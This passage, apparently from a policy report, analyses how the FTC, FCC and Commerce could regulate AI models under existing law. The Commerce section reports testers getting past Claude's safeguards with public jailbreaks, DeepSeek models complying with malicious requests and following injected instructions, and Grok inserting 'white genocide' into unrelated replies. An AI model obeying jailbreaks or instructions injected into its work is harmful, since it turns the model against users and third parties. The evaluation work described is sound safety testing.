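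Rytr, the fifth company in Operation AI Comply, sold a writing tool with a feature that turned a few words from a user into a detailed customer review, including details the user had never supplied. Rytr had not misrepresented its product, but the FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, and it voted 3–2 for a settlement that barred the company from offering the feature. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy association IAPP, *A view from DC*, he argued that the FTC had not proved substantial and unavoidable injury, and he warned against punishing the maker of a multipurpose tool for what its users might do with it. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside as legally unsupported and a burden on innovation.

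If the order had stood, the FTC could have used the same reasoning against the developers of general-purpose models, since ChatGPT and Claude can also write fake reviews. Ferguson was probably right that the evidence of harm was weak, because the FTC had not identified a shopper who was fooled by a review written with Rytr. But his position would also protect a developer that knows its model is causing harm and does nothing, unless the FTC can show the injury directly.

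In September 2025 the FTC used its power under Section 6(b) to open an inquiry into chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from the time users spend, and what they tell parents. The FTC needed no AI statute to ask these questions about how a model behaves after release. The answers could support later cases, such as one against a company that advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed otherwise.

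### The theory behind the accuracy statement

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), docket FTC-2026-0859, is a more ambitious use of the ban on deception. The FTC proposed it on July 1 in response to Trump's December 2025 order.

The FTC argues that people use AI to get accurate predictions, recommendations or decisions, and that AI companies encourage this by representing, expressly or by implication, that their systems give the best output current technology allows. It quotes xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure." It also cites one developer's finding that, more than 90 percent of the time, consumers accept AI output without checking it. The FTC concludes that a reasonable consumer expects accuracy unless the company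 says otherwise.

A company that deliberately steers its model toward some other goal without telling users is therefore probably deceiving them. The FTC's examples include a developer that trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts, and one that changes answers because of public pressure. The FTC objects only to inaccuracy that a company has chosen. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, notes that the agency generally does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits.

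The FTC extends its consumer protection argument to state law by treating the company's motive as irrelevant. A developer that changes its model's output under state pressure without telling its users deceives them just as if the change had been its own idea. A state cannot require a company to break federal law, so the FTC reasons that a state law with this effect is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme.

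Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, which disadvantages many mothers. To avoid liability under a state discrimination law, the developer adjusts the model to ignore the gaps. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has to tell the employer if the adjustment moves the ranking away from what the employer expected. A line in the terms of service is not enough. The FTC wants disclosures to be clear and prominent, and more so the further a model departs from what users expect. Steptoe observes that the FTC gives companies little guidance on what disclosure would be sufficient.

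Ferguson presented the proposal as a way to gather experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends." The case for it is stronger than that phrase suggests. People cannot see how a company has tuned a model, and many rely on models for advice about money or health. If a company sold a chatbot as impartial but secretly trained it to favor one political party or an advertiser's drug, most people would call that deception. EFF, which opposes the statement, accepts that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs a product to do something other than what it promised. The FTC also lets companies build a model with any slant, provided they disclose it.

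Some supporters want the FTC to go further. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, calls the proposal an important step. It asks the FTC to make companies disclose when an answer relies heavily on the state media of adversaries such as Russia, China or Iran. It also suggests that developers that advertise accuracy should be able to show where their main data comes from.

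### The objections

Critics first dispute the idea that a model has an accurate state from which a developer can depart. As EFF explains, training on text alone produces a model that predicts likely words and is not much use for anything else. Developers then train it further on human judgments about which answers are better, which requires them to make choices. Accuracy is easy to define for a model that reads X-rays, because doctors can establish whether the patient had the disease, but nobody can define a single accurate version of a chatbot that answers questions about taxes, history and marriage. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the theory as intuitively appealing but says that it rests on a misunderstanding of how developers build AI systems.

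The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that reducing bias does not always make a model less accurate. In the hiring example, a model trained on a company's past hiring decisions predicts whom managers used to choose, and an adjustment to reduce bias may make it better at predicting who will do the job well. The FTC would have to decide in each case which prediction the employer wanted. It could do this for one product with good records, but not for AI in general.

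EFF also objects to the proposal on First Amendment grounds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and wrote that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased." EFF argues that training a model involves similar choices. It compares the proposal to a rule that, because newspapers promise the truth, any paper the government finds slanted must change its coverage or print a warning. It also argues that the FTC has taken a side, since its examples of distortion include a company pursuing "so-called 'equity.'" In EFF's view, the disclosure option does not solve the problem, because the government can normally require companies to publish only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their products. EFF argues that a notice admitting that a company puts ideology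 above accuracy does not meet that standard on either count.

The FTC can reply that the First Amendment does not protect false commercial claims. That argument would be strong in a case about a specific promise that a company secretly broke. It would be much weaker if the company had promised only that its model gives good answers, because a court would then have to decide which answers were good. EFF proposes safer kinds of disclosure, such as publishing the system prompt, the written instructions a developer gives its model before each conversation.

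The evidence for what consumers expect is also thin. EFF points out that the FTC cites no surveys, no complaints and no studies of how consumers understand AI systems. The finding that people rarely check answers shows that they trust AI, but not that they expect it to put accuracy ahead of every other goal. The companies the FTC quotes also promise different things. xAI advertises unfiltered answers, while Anthropic lists safety before accuracy. Courts have let the FTC find an implied claim without a survey when the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, but they are less likely to accept that consumers expect the same thing from a whole industry when its companies advertise their differences.

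Preemption is the weakest part of the proposal. Guidance is not binding, so it cannot displace a state law. According to EFF, the only case the FTC cites on preemption concerned a Michigan law on the finances of interstate gas pipelines, a field over which Congress had given a federal agency detailed control. Section 5 gives the FTC no such control over AI. Preemption is also harder to argue when a company can satisfy both Section 5 and state law by telling its users what it has done, because the two laws then don't conflict. Steptoe describes clear notices as one way to comply with both the FTC Act and a law like Colorado's.

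The only state law that the critics and law firms report the FTC naming is Colorado's, which the legislature had already replaced with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to EFF, the new law limits developers' liability to uses they intended or marketed, and it requires developers to document their systems and deployers to notify consumers. Neither duty requires anyone to change a truthful answer. An actual conflict would require a state law that forces a company both to change its model's answers and to hide the change, and EFF says the FTC has not found such a law.

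Groups that seldom agree on regulation criticized the statement. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations urged the FTC to withdraw it. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which usually wants a stronger FTC, wrote that the agency was claiming more power than Congress had granted and damaging its own credibility by adopting a political agenda. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that replacing many regulators with one does not help if that regulator still burdens innovation and expression. The attorney general of Massachusetts filed a comment with 20 others, most of whose states have AI laws or bills to defend.

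EFF's worry about selective enforcement is harder to resolve by redrafting the statement. In 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and EFF knows of no FTC investigation of xAI over this or similar episodes. Trump has called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," and since *Trump v. Slaughter* he can dismiss any commissioner who disagrees with him about a company. Accuracy is a loose standard that gives the FTC wide discretion over whom to pursue, and a future president could use it against models that express doubt about climate change.

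As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of the statement. BCLP (2026), another law firm, says policy statements are normally the least binding form of guidance and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. The theory would not get a real test until a company refused to settle.

### What Section 5 can reach in a frontier model

False safety claims are the clearest case for FTC enforcement. Customers, including businesses that build on these models, rely on the test results developers publish and the safeguards they say they will apply before release. If a developer promised to test every model for dangerous cyber abilities and then skipped the test, the FTC could bring a deception case much like the ones against DoNotPay and Workado. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to enforce the commitments that leading developers made at the White House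 in September in the same way. The promise has to be specific, however, because no court would hold a company to a statement that it takes safety seriously. Developers can therefore reduce their risk by promising less.

Some careless releases could also count as unfair, on the theory that the FTC already uses against careless data security. If a developer released a model after its own staff had warned that the safeguards did not work, and its customers then lost money, it would be in a similar position to a company that let hackers in. Besides proving its case, the FTC would have to write a precise order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required a reasonable security program without saying what the company had to do. An order to test models "adequately" could fail for the same reason, and the FTC would need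 technical staff to write a better one.

Ferguson has become more willing to try. At an event on September 25, 2026, he rejected the idea that a company can blame its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, for what it told them to do, but he repeated that it was too early for new laws. Five days later the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC had opened it earlier in the year and expected to demand information within weeks. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the investigation to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The FTC probably could not sue METR under Section 5, but it can demand documents from a nonprofit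 that may have evidence about someone else.

Section 5 does not require developers to get the FTC's approval before releasing a model. If a developer has made no claims and caused no injury, the FTC has nothing to allege. The FTC came closest to supervising products in advance in its 2019 settlement with Facebook, which paid $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and accept an outside assessor. A similar order could require a frontier developer to test each new model and keep the results for the FTC to inspect. But Facebook carried out the reviews itself and did not need the FTC's approval to launch. The FTC obtained those terms only after Facebook had broken an order, and they bound no other company.

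## The Federal Communications Commission and the net neutrality precedent

The FCC regulates phone companies, broadcasters, cable systems and the use of the airwaves, but it has never regulated software developers. When Trump told it to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, he was asking it to find the power to regulate them in the Communications Act of 1934, which Congress last overhauled in 1996.

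The FCC has already tried to extend the same statute to broadband. For about twenty years its members fought with internet providers, states and one another over net neutrality, the principle that providers should not block or slow lawful traffic or charge websites for priority.

### Telecommunications services and information services

The 1996 amendments put the services that matter here into two categories. A company offers a telecommunications service if it sells the public the transmission of information "without change in the form or content." Ordinary phone service is the standard example. Title II of the Act treats such a company as a common carrier, which must serve everyone at reasonable rates and may not discriminate unreasonably among customers. The FCC can make detailed rules for common carriers and fine them.

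An information service, such as voicemail or a website, offers a "capability for generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" or otherwise using information through telecommunications. Information services fall under Title I, which gives the FCC general jurisdiction over interstate communication by wire or radio but places almost no duties on companies. Under the Act, the FCC may treat a company as a common carrier only when the company is providing a telecommunications service.

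The FCC has some "ancillary" power beyond these explicit grants. In 1968 the Supreme Court let it regulate cable television, which the Act did not then mention, because cable could undermine the local broadcasters the FCC had a duty to license. To use ancillary power, the FCC must show that the subject falls within Title I and that its rule helps it carry out a specific duty Congress gave it elsewhere in the Act.

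A 2005 case suggests that this power is a poor fit for AI. The FCC had ordered makers of digital televisions to include technology that recognized an anti-piracy code in broadcasts. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order because Title I covers transmission, and the order governed what a television did after receiving the program. With a chatbot, the network transmits the user's question and the model's answer, but the developer trains the model and runs it in a data center, separately from that transmission.

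### Twenty years of changing categories

In 2002 a Republican-led FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, which spared cable companies from having to open their lines to rival internet providers. Brand X, a small provider in California, sued. The question was whether a cable company "offers" transmission when it sells transmission bundled with email and web access. In *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court found the word ambiguous and deferred to the FCC, 6 to 3. Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that brings pizzas to customers' homes but denies that it offers delivery. Because the Court upheld the FCC's classification only as a permissible reading of the statute, a later FCC could reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service.

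The FCC then tried to enforce net neutrality without reclassifying broadband. In 2008 it relied on its ancillary power to order Comcast to stop interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. The D.C. Circuit overturned the order in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010). The FCC had tied its order mainly to Congress's statements of internet policy, and the court held that statements of policy do not delegate power.

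Later in 2010 the FCC adopted general rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination, and required providers to disclose how they manage traffic. This time it relied on Section 706 of the 1996 law, which directs it to encourage the spread of advanced networks by removing barriers to investment. It reasoned that good websites attract people to broadband and that the extra demand leads to investment in better networks. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted this theory, again with deference, but struck down the rules on blocking and discrimination because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies that the FCC had declined to classify as common carriers. The court upheld the disclosure rule because it imposed no such duties.

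In 2015 the FCC's Democratic majority took the obvious next step the court had left open. It reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service under Title II and banned blocking, slowing and paid priority, but promised not to use many of the powers that came with the change, such as setting prices. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order 2 to 1 in 2016. Under *Brand X* the FCC could choose either category if it gave good reasons, and the FCC had argued that customers now used broadband mainly to reach other companies' websites.

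Republicans took control of the FCC in 2017 and reversed the classification. They also concluded that Section 706 gave the agency no regulatory power, and they barred states from adopting net neutrality rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit again deferred to the FCC and upheld the new classification, but a 2–1 majority struck down the blanket ban on state rules. The court held that where the FCC has no authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law." The FCC had given up its authority over broadband providers' conduct when it moved them out of Title II, though it could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with a federal rule. California enforced its own net neutrality law, and another appeals court refused to block it in 2022.

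Democrats on the FCC restored Title II in April 2024, and providers challenged the order in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A panel put the order on hold that August, relying largely on the major questions doctrine, according to Notice & Comment. On January 2, 2025, a different panel struck it down based only on the best reading of the Act, since *Loper Bright* had ended deference to agencies' interpretations. In a passage quoted by the Free State Foundation (2025), a think tank that opposed the rules, the judges held that broadband providers "offer only an 'information service.'" *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Polk, notes that the panel therefore did not have to decide whether the major questions doctrine also barred the order. The full court declined to rehear the case in March 2025. That August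 the rules' supporters decided not to seek Supreme Court review, though they called the ruling "spectacularly wrong," according to Law360's *In re* case page.

### What the dispute means for a rule on AI models

Because of these reversals, providers could not plan around any version of the rules, and the states filled the gaps. Under deference, an FCC classification of AI models would have been open to the same reversals. After *Loper Bright*, a court ruling that the Act does not cover model developers would bind later commissions too, and only Congress or a higher court could change it. The FCC would therefore have one real chance to claim this power, from a weaker position than it had on broadband.

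The problem is that a chatbot fits the definition of an information service almost word for word. It processes what a user types and generates something new, whereas a telecommunications service delivers the user's own information unchanged. Judges in the net neutrality litigation disagreed for years about how to classify broadband, but the Sixth Circuit wrote that "everyone agrees" that the online services people reach through it are information services.

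*Mozilla* is a further obstacle, though Trump's order avoids the FCC's 2017 mistake of trying to clear away state rules while adopting hardly any of its own. The order suggests a federal standard that would displace conflicting state ones, which is how preemption by an agency normally works. But the FCC would then have to claim power over AI developers openly, and its chairman, Carr, has argued for years that it has little power over the internet. He voted for the 2017 repeal and against the FCC's 2024 order.

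A closer precedent is the 2024 proposal by the FCC's Democratic majority to make broadcasters ask whether political ads contained AI-generated content and, if so, disclose it on the air. Carr voted against the proposal and argued that it was unlawful. The chairman of the Federal Election Commission wrote that the FCC "lacks legal authority" to impose such a rule on political messages, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal at least applied to companies that hold FCC licenses, which AI developers do not need. Bode (2026), a critic of Carr who writes for Techdirt, argues that Carr repeatedly pressures companies he does not regulate while denying that he has the power to protect consumers from the companies he does regulate.

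### A proceeding that has not begun

Carr announced on December 12, 2025, the day after Trump signed the order, that the FCC would begin the proceeding, as Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*. A year later, the FCC does not appear to have done so. Its deadline to begin depends on a list of state laws that Commerce has not published. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, has more than a hundred entries, and the only one with AI in its title concerns robocalls and robotexts. The agenda includes only rules likely to affect many small businesses, so it could omit the proceeding. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), which reviewed the year's federal attempts at preemption on November 29, mentions no FCC proceeding either.

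Since the proceeding has no notice or docket, nobody has commented on the proposed standard itself. The arguments about the FCC's authority come from an earlier inquiry. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the FCC to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's work. That September Carr said the FCC would explore whether it could block "heavy handed" state laws. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that experts doubted it could. According to the business news site PYMNTS, Carr pointed to Sections 253 and 332 of the Act. Section 253 bars state and local rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service. Section 332 limits state and local control over wireless service.

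On September 30, 2025, the FCC opened an inquiry into local obstacles to laying cable, such as slow permits and high fees. In one paragraph, it asked whether state laws that limit uses of AI might effectively prohibit phone companies from offering service over their wires. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and phone companies, urged the FCC to use Section 253 and to extend the inquiry to restrictions on AI, citing companies' use of AI to detect fraud, route calls and answer customers. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2025) made a similar case, citing AI that manages networks and repairs faults.

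The opposition was larger and included twenty-two states and the District of Columbia, which replied in December in *Reply Comments of the States* (Arizona, California and other states, 2025). Utah and Tennessee, both led by Republicans, were among them. The states pointed out that neither the FCC nor its supporters had defined AI, which the states described as a kind of software found in everything from shopping sites to self-driving cars. They argued that the FCC's theory would let it stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations. They also relied on *Mozilla* and the Sixth Circuit's ruling to argue that AI is an information service and that the FCC cannot preempt state regulation of it. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group, it also told the FCC that Congress had given the agency no such jurisdiction, as did the Surveillance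 Technology Oversight Project and Free Press.

The FCC then seems to have let the question drop. In June 2026 it followed up the inquiry with a notice, *Build America* (2026), proposing rules on local permits and fees. The rules would presume that a local government had broken the law if it took more than 120 days to process a permit, and would tie fees to the government's actual costs. No heading in the notice concerns AI, and *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) discusses only permits, fees and construction. The last comments were due on November 5, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026).

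Even this narrower plan may exceed the FCC's power. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, Gomez (2026) supported asking for comments but noted that Section 253 lets the FCC preempt "such statute, regulation, or legal requirement" once it finds a violation. She reads this as letting the FCC preempt state rules case by case, and she asked whether a blanket rule would survive *Loper Bright*. If she is right, the FCC could not use Section 253 to preempt state AI laws as a group, even where it had jurisdiction.

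### The best arguments for FCC authority

The supporters' argument about networks has some merit. A state law might require companies to notify people and offer human review whenever software makes a decision that affects them. A phone company that uses AI to block millions of scam calls a day would have to switch off its filter to comply. The FCC has long held that a state rule violates Section 253 if it "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete, and an appeals court accepted that standard in 2020. The FCC might therefore persuade a court that the state cannot apply its law to call filtering. The state would reply that Section 253 protects evenhanded rules that are necessary to safeguard consumers.

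A victory of that kind would affect one use of AI by one kind of company. The FCC's claims to preempt are most natural for phone networks. In October 2026, at AT&T's request, the FCC drafted an order to override California's rules on retiring old copper phone lines, according to *FCC Circulating Order to Preempt California Copper Retirement Rules* (Neenan, 2026). Section 253 also only removes state rules and gives the FCC no power to make AI developers report anything.

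Section 706 is a better basis for a federal disclosure standard. In *Verizon*, the D.C. Circuit agreed that the FCC could act on online conditions that affect demand for broadband, and the rule that survived required disclosure. The FCC could argue that AI services now drive much of the demand for fast networks, that dozens of differing state laws hold those services back, and that one national standard would encourage investment. This argument would at least tie the standard to a duty Congress gave the agency.

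However, the rule in *Verizon* bound internet providers, and the FCC has never used Section 706 to regulate the companies whose services travel over their lines. The court also reached its conclusion by deferring to the agency, which courts no longer do. The FCC would first have to abandon its 2017 position that Section 706 gives it no regulatory power, and a judge would probably give little weight to a reversal made in order to regulate AI. If increasing demand for broadband were enough to bring a service under Section 706, the FCC could also regulate video games, online banking and any other popular use of the internet, and a claim that broad would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

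Supporters could also argue that federal law preempts state AI laws even if the FCC sets no standard. In 2018 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stopped Minnesota from regulating Charter's internet-based phone service. It reasoned that state regulation conflicts with Congress's policy of leaving information services unregulated. If chatbots are information services, the same reasoning might protect their developers. But *Mozilla* supports the opposite conclusion, and when the Supreme Court declined to hear the Minnesota case, Justices Thomas and Gorsuch doubted that a federal policy of not regulating counts as law that can displace a state's. In 2024 another appeals court let New York cap the price of broadband for poor households. In September 2026 a cable industry group was still arguing that the FCC can stop states from regulating broadband rates, as Law360's *Cable Biz Insists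 FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reported.

The FCC does far better when it imposes disclosure or reporting duties on companies that Congress clearly placed under it. In 2021 Congress told it to require labels that show the price and speed of broadband plans, and providers now publish them. In August 2025, seven months after rejecting net neutrality, the Sixth Circuit upheld the FCC's rules on reporting data breaches by 2 to 1, without deferring to the agency. Those rules apply to phone companies, which are common carriers, and the Act requires carriers' practices to be just and reasonable. No comparable provision covers model developers, so a reporting standard for them would very probably fail in court without a new statute.

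### AI voices on the phone

The FCC can regulate AI on phone calls under existing law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally prohibits using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call cellphones without the recipient's prior consent. In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Within weeks the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 law. People who receive illegal calls can sue for at least $500 a call, so the ruling exposed mass callers who use AI voices to large claims.

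The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising the number they came from. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried them, paid $1 million to settle a related case. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression. The FCC took no action against the maker of the voice-cloning software, and the 1991 law, which regulates calls, gave it no obvious way to do so.

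In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The FCC's ruling that the law covers AI-generated voices should survive, since a computer-generated voice is artificial in any ordinary sense. In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI, both when they ask for consent and during the call. The August 2026 agenda still listed that proceeding under long-term actions.

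Congress also let the FCC exempt calls that are free to the recipient, so the FCC can loosen the law as well as enforce it. On August 31, 2026, the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let all political callers use prerecorded or AI voices on cellphones without consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that the group proposed limiting callers to three calls per number in 30 days and requiring them to provide an automated way to opt out. Such calls to home landlines have been legal since 1992, and the FCC already exempts some cellphone calls about package deliveries.

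Club for Growth argues that the current rules chill political speech and that AI would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. The landline precedent gives the group a reasonable legal argument. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, objected on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center that the change could spread "deepfakes" that mimic familiar voices. Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, also opposed the change. The exemption would cover live conversations with a language model as well as recordings. A lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that such a system could make false promises about a candidate.

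Laws against fraud and voter intimidation would still apply, but a consent requirement is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove that a call was deceptive. The petition was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterm elections, and the FCC does not appear to have ruled on it since.

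## The Department of Commerce: model testing, reporting duties and export controls

The Department of Commerce already does two of the main jobs that a regulator of AI models would have. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and it issues export rules that companies must obey or face prosecution. These jobs belong to separate bureaus. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has the technical staff but cannot compel companies to do anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has that power only under statutes that Congress wrote for exports and national defense.

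### A testing center that no statute created

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as a measurement laboratory. It develops test methods and technical standards, which are voluntary unless another agency or a contract requires them. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress extended this work to AI and told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Neither the 1901 law nor the 2020 act mentions CAISI, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its authority comes from NIST, which has no power to regulate AI developers.

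Congress has funded the center but has never set its name or duties in law, so the Secretary of Commerce can change both. Howard Lutnick did so on June 3, 2025, when he removed "safety" from its name. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and pledged that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He also said the center would ensure that commercial systems stayed secure. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory."

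NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's newest name, describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems. The center's evaluations are unclassified and are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The National Security Agency leads the classified cyber tests that Trump ordered in June 2026. The center must also look for back doors in foreign adversaries' systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

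### What the center has tested

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That fall it and its British counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got around the model's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose. Anthropic released the model, as it was free to do regardless of the test results.

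Since the change of name, the center's best-known public evaluations have been of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When given plainly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions they encountered while working. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance. In 2026 the center assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16.

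DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone can use to run the models. CAISI can therefore test these models without the developers' permission, but it needs permission to test an unreleased American model. If a leading developer stopped sending its models before release, CAISI could not delay their release and would have to test them afterward, with the same access as any other customer.

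The public also now sees less of the center's work. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. Outsiders cannot judge either view without published results.

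Some work still reaches the public through partners. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of test questions to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Officials still need access to a model to test it with the benchmark.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would establish the center by statute. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, had introduced it a week earlier. The bill would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would measure the risks of frontier systems, help federal and private bodies exchange information, and work with other countries' safety institutes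 (Office of Congresswoman Foushee, 2026).

The House Science Committee added tasks by voice vote, including tracking progress toward AI that does AI research on its own, according to the committee's record of the amendments. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte proposed raising the bill's funding from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

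None of the listed tasks gives CAISI the power to demand a model or delay its release. The version that the House Science Committee (2026) took up leaves that question to a study by the Secretary of Commerce, which would cover "any additional authority the Center should have" and whether to make the center a separate agency within the department. The bill would therefore make CAISI harder to abolish or redirect, but developers could still refuse to work with it.

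The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill. If both chambers have not passed it by the time this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Obernolte has also included the center in a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would preempt many state AI laws, which makes it much more contentious than the standalone bill, which passed committee with no votes against it.

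### Export controls on model weights

BIS gets its main power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a license before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad, and willful violators face up to 20 years in prison. Congress exempted most of BIS's work under the law from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). BIS can therefore issue rules without taking public comments, and a developer challenging a rule could not rely on the APA provision on which *Loper Bright* rests. The developer could still argue that BIS had gone beyond its statute, but courts usually review such claims more narrowly.

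Most of the bureau's AI controls have concerned chips, but in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued a rule that also covered models. The rule required a license to export a model's weights if the developer kept them private and had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted most companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries. The bureau left out open-weight models, and private models weaker than the best open one, because controlling them would have achieved little.

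The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest the federal government has come to licensing frontier models. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with much of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the department told BIS officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement later. Older controls on chips stayed in effect, as the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted. BIS also warned exporters that they may need a license if they know that a buyer will use chips to train models for military intelligence, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*.

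The department has struggled to replace Biden's framework. On March 5, 2026, it said it was debating new rules that would not resemble that "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, but people who knew the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too. The department withdrew the draft from White House review later that month. Freifeld (2026) reported that a former official thought the withdrawal reflected a split within the administration between seeking global dominance in AI and protecting national security.

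In the spring of 2026 the formal repeal was still only a plan on the government's regulatory agenda, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. Until BIS publishes the repeal, the control on weights stays in the regulations, and only an instruction from a Commerce official keeps it from having any effect. In practice, no one needs a license under that rule to send a frontier model's weights abroad. A later official could lift the instruction, though companies would argue that they had relied on it.

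### The Defense Production Act and training reports

The other power BIS can use on developers comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to supply the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and pay companies to expand production. Section 705 also lets the president obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means, when he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A person who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but the prison term may deter its executives.

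In October 2023 President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, to direct Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety tests. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the administration was about to begin enforcing the requirement. BIS first ran a pilot survey and then, in September 2024, proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

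The proposal would have worked in stages:

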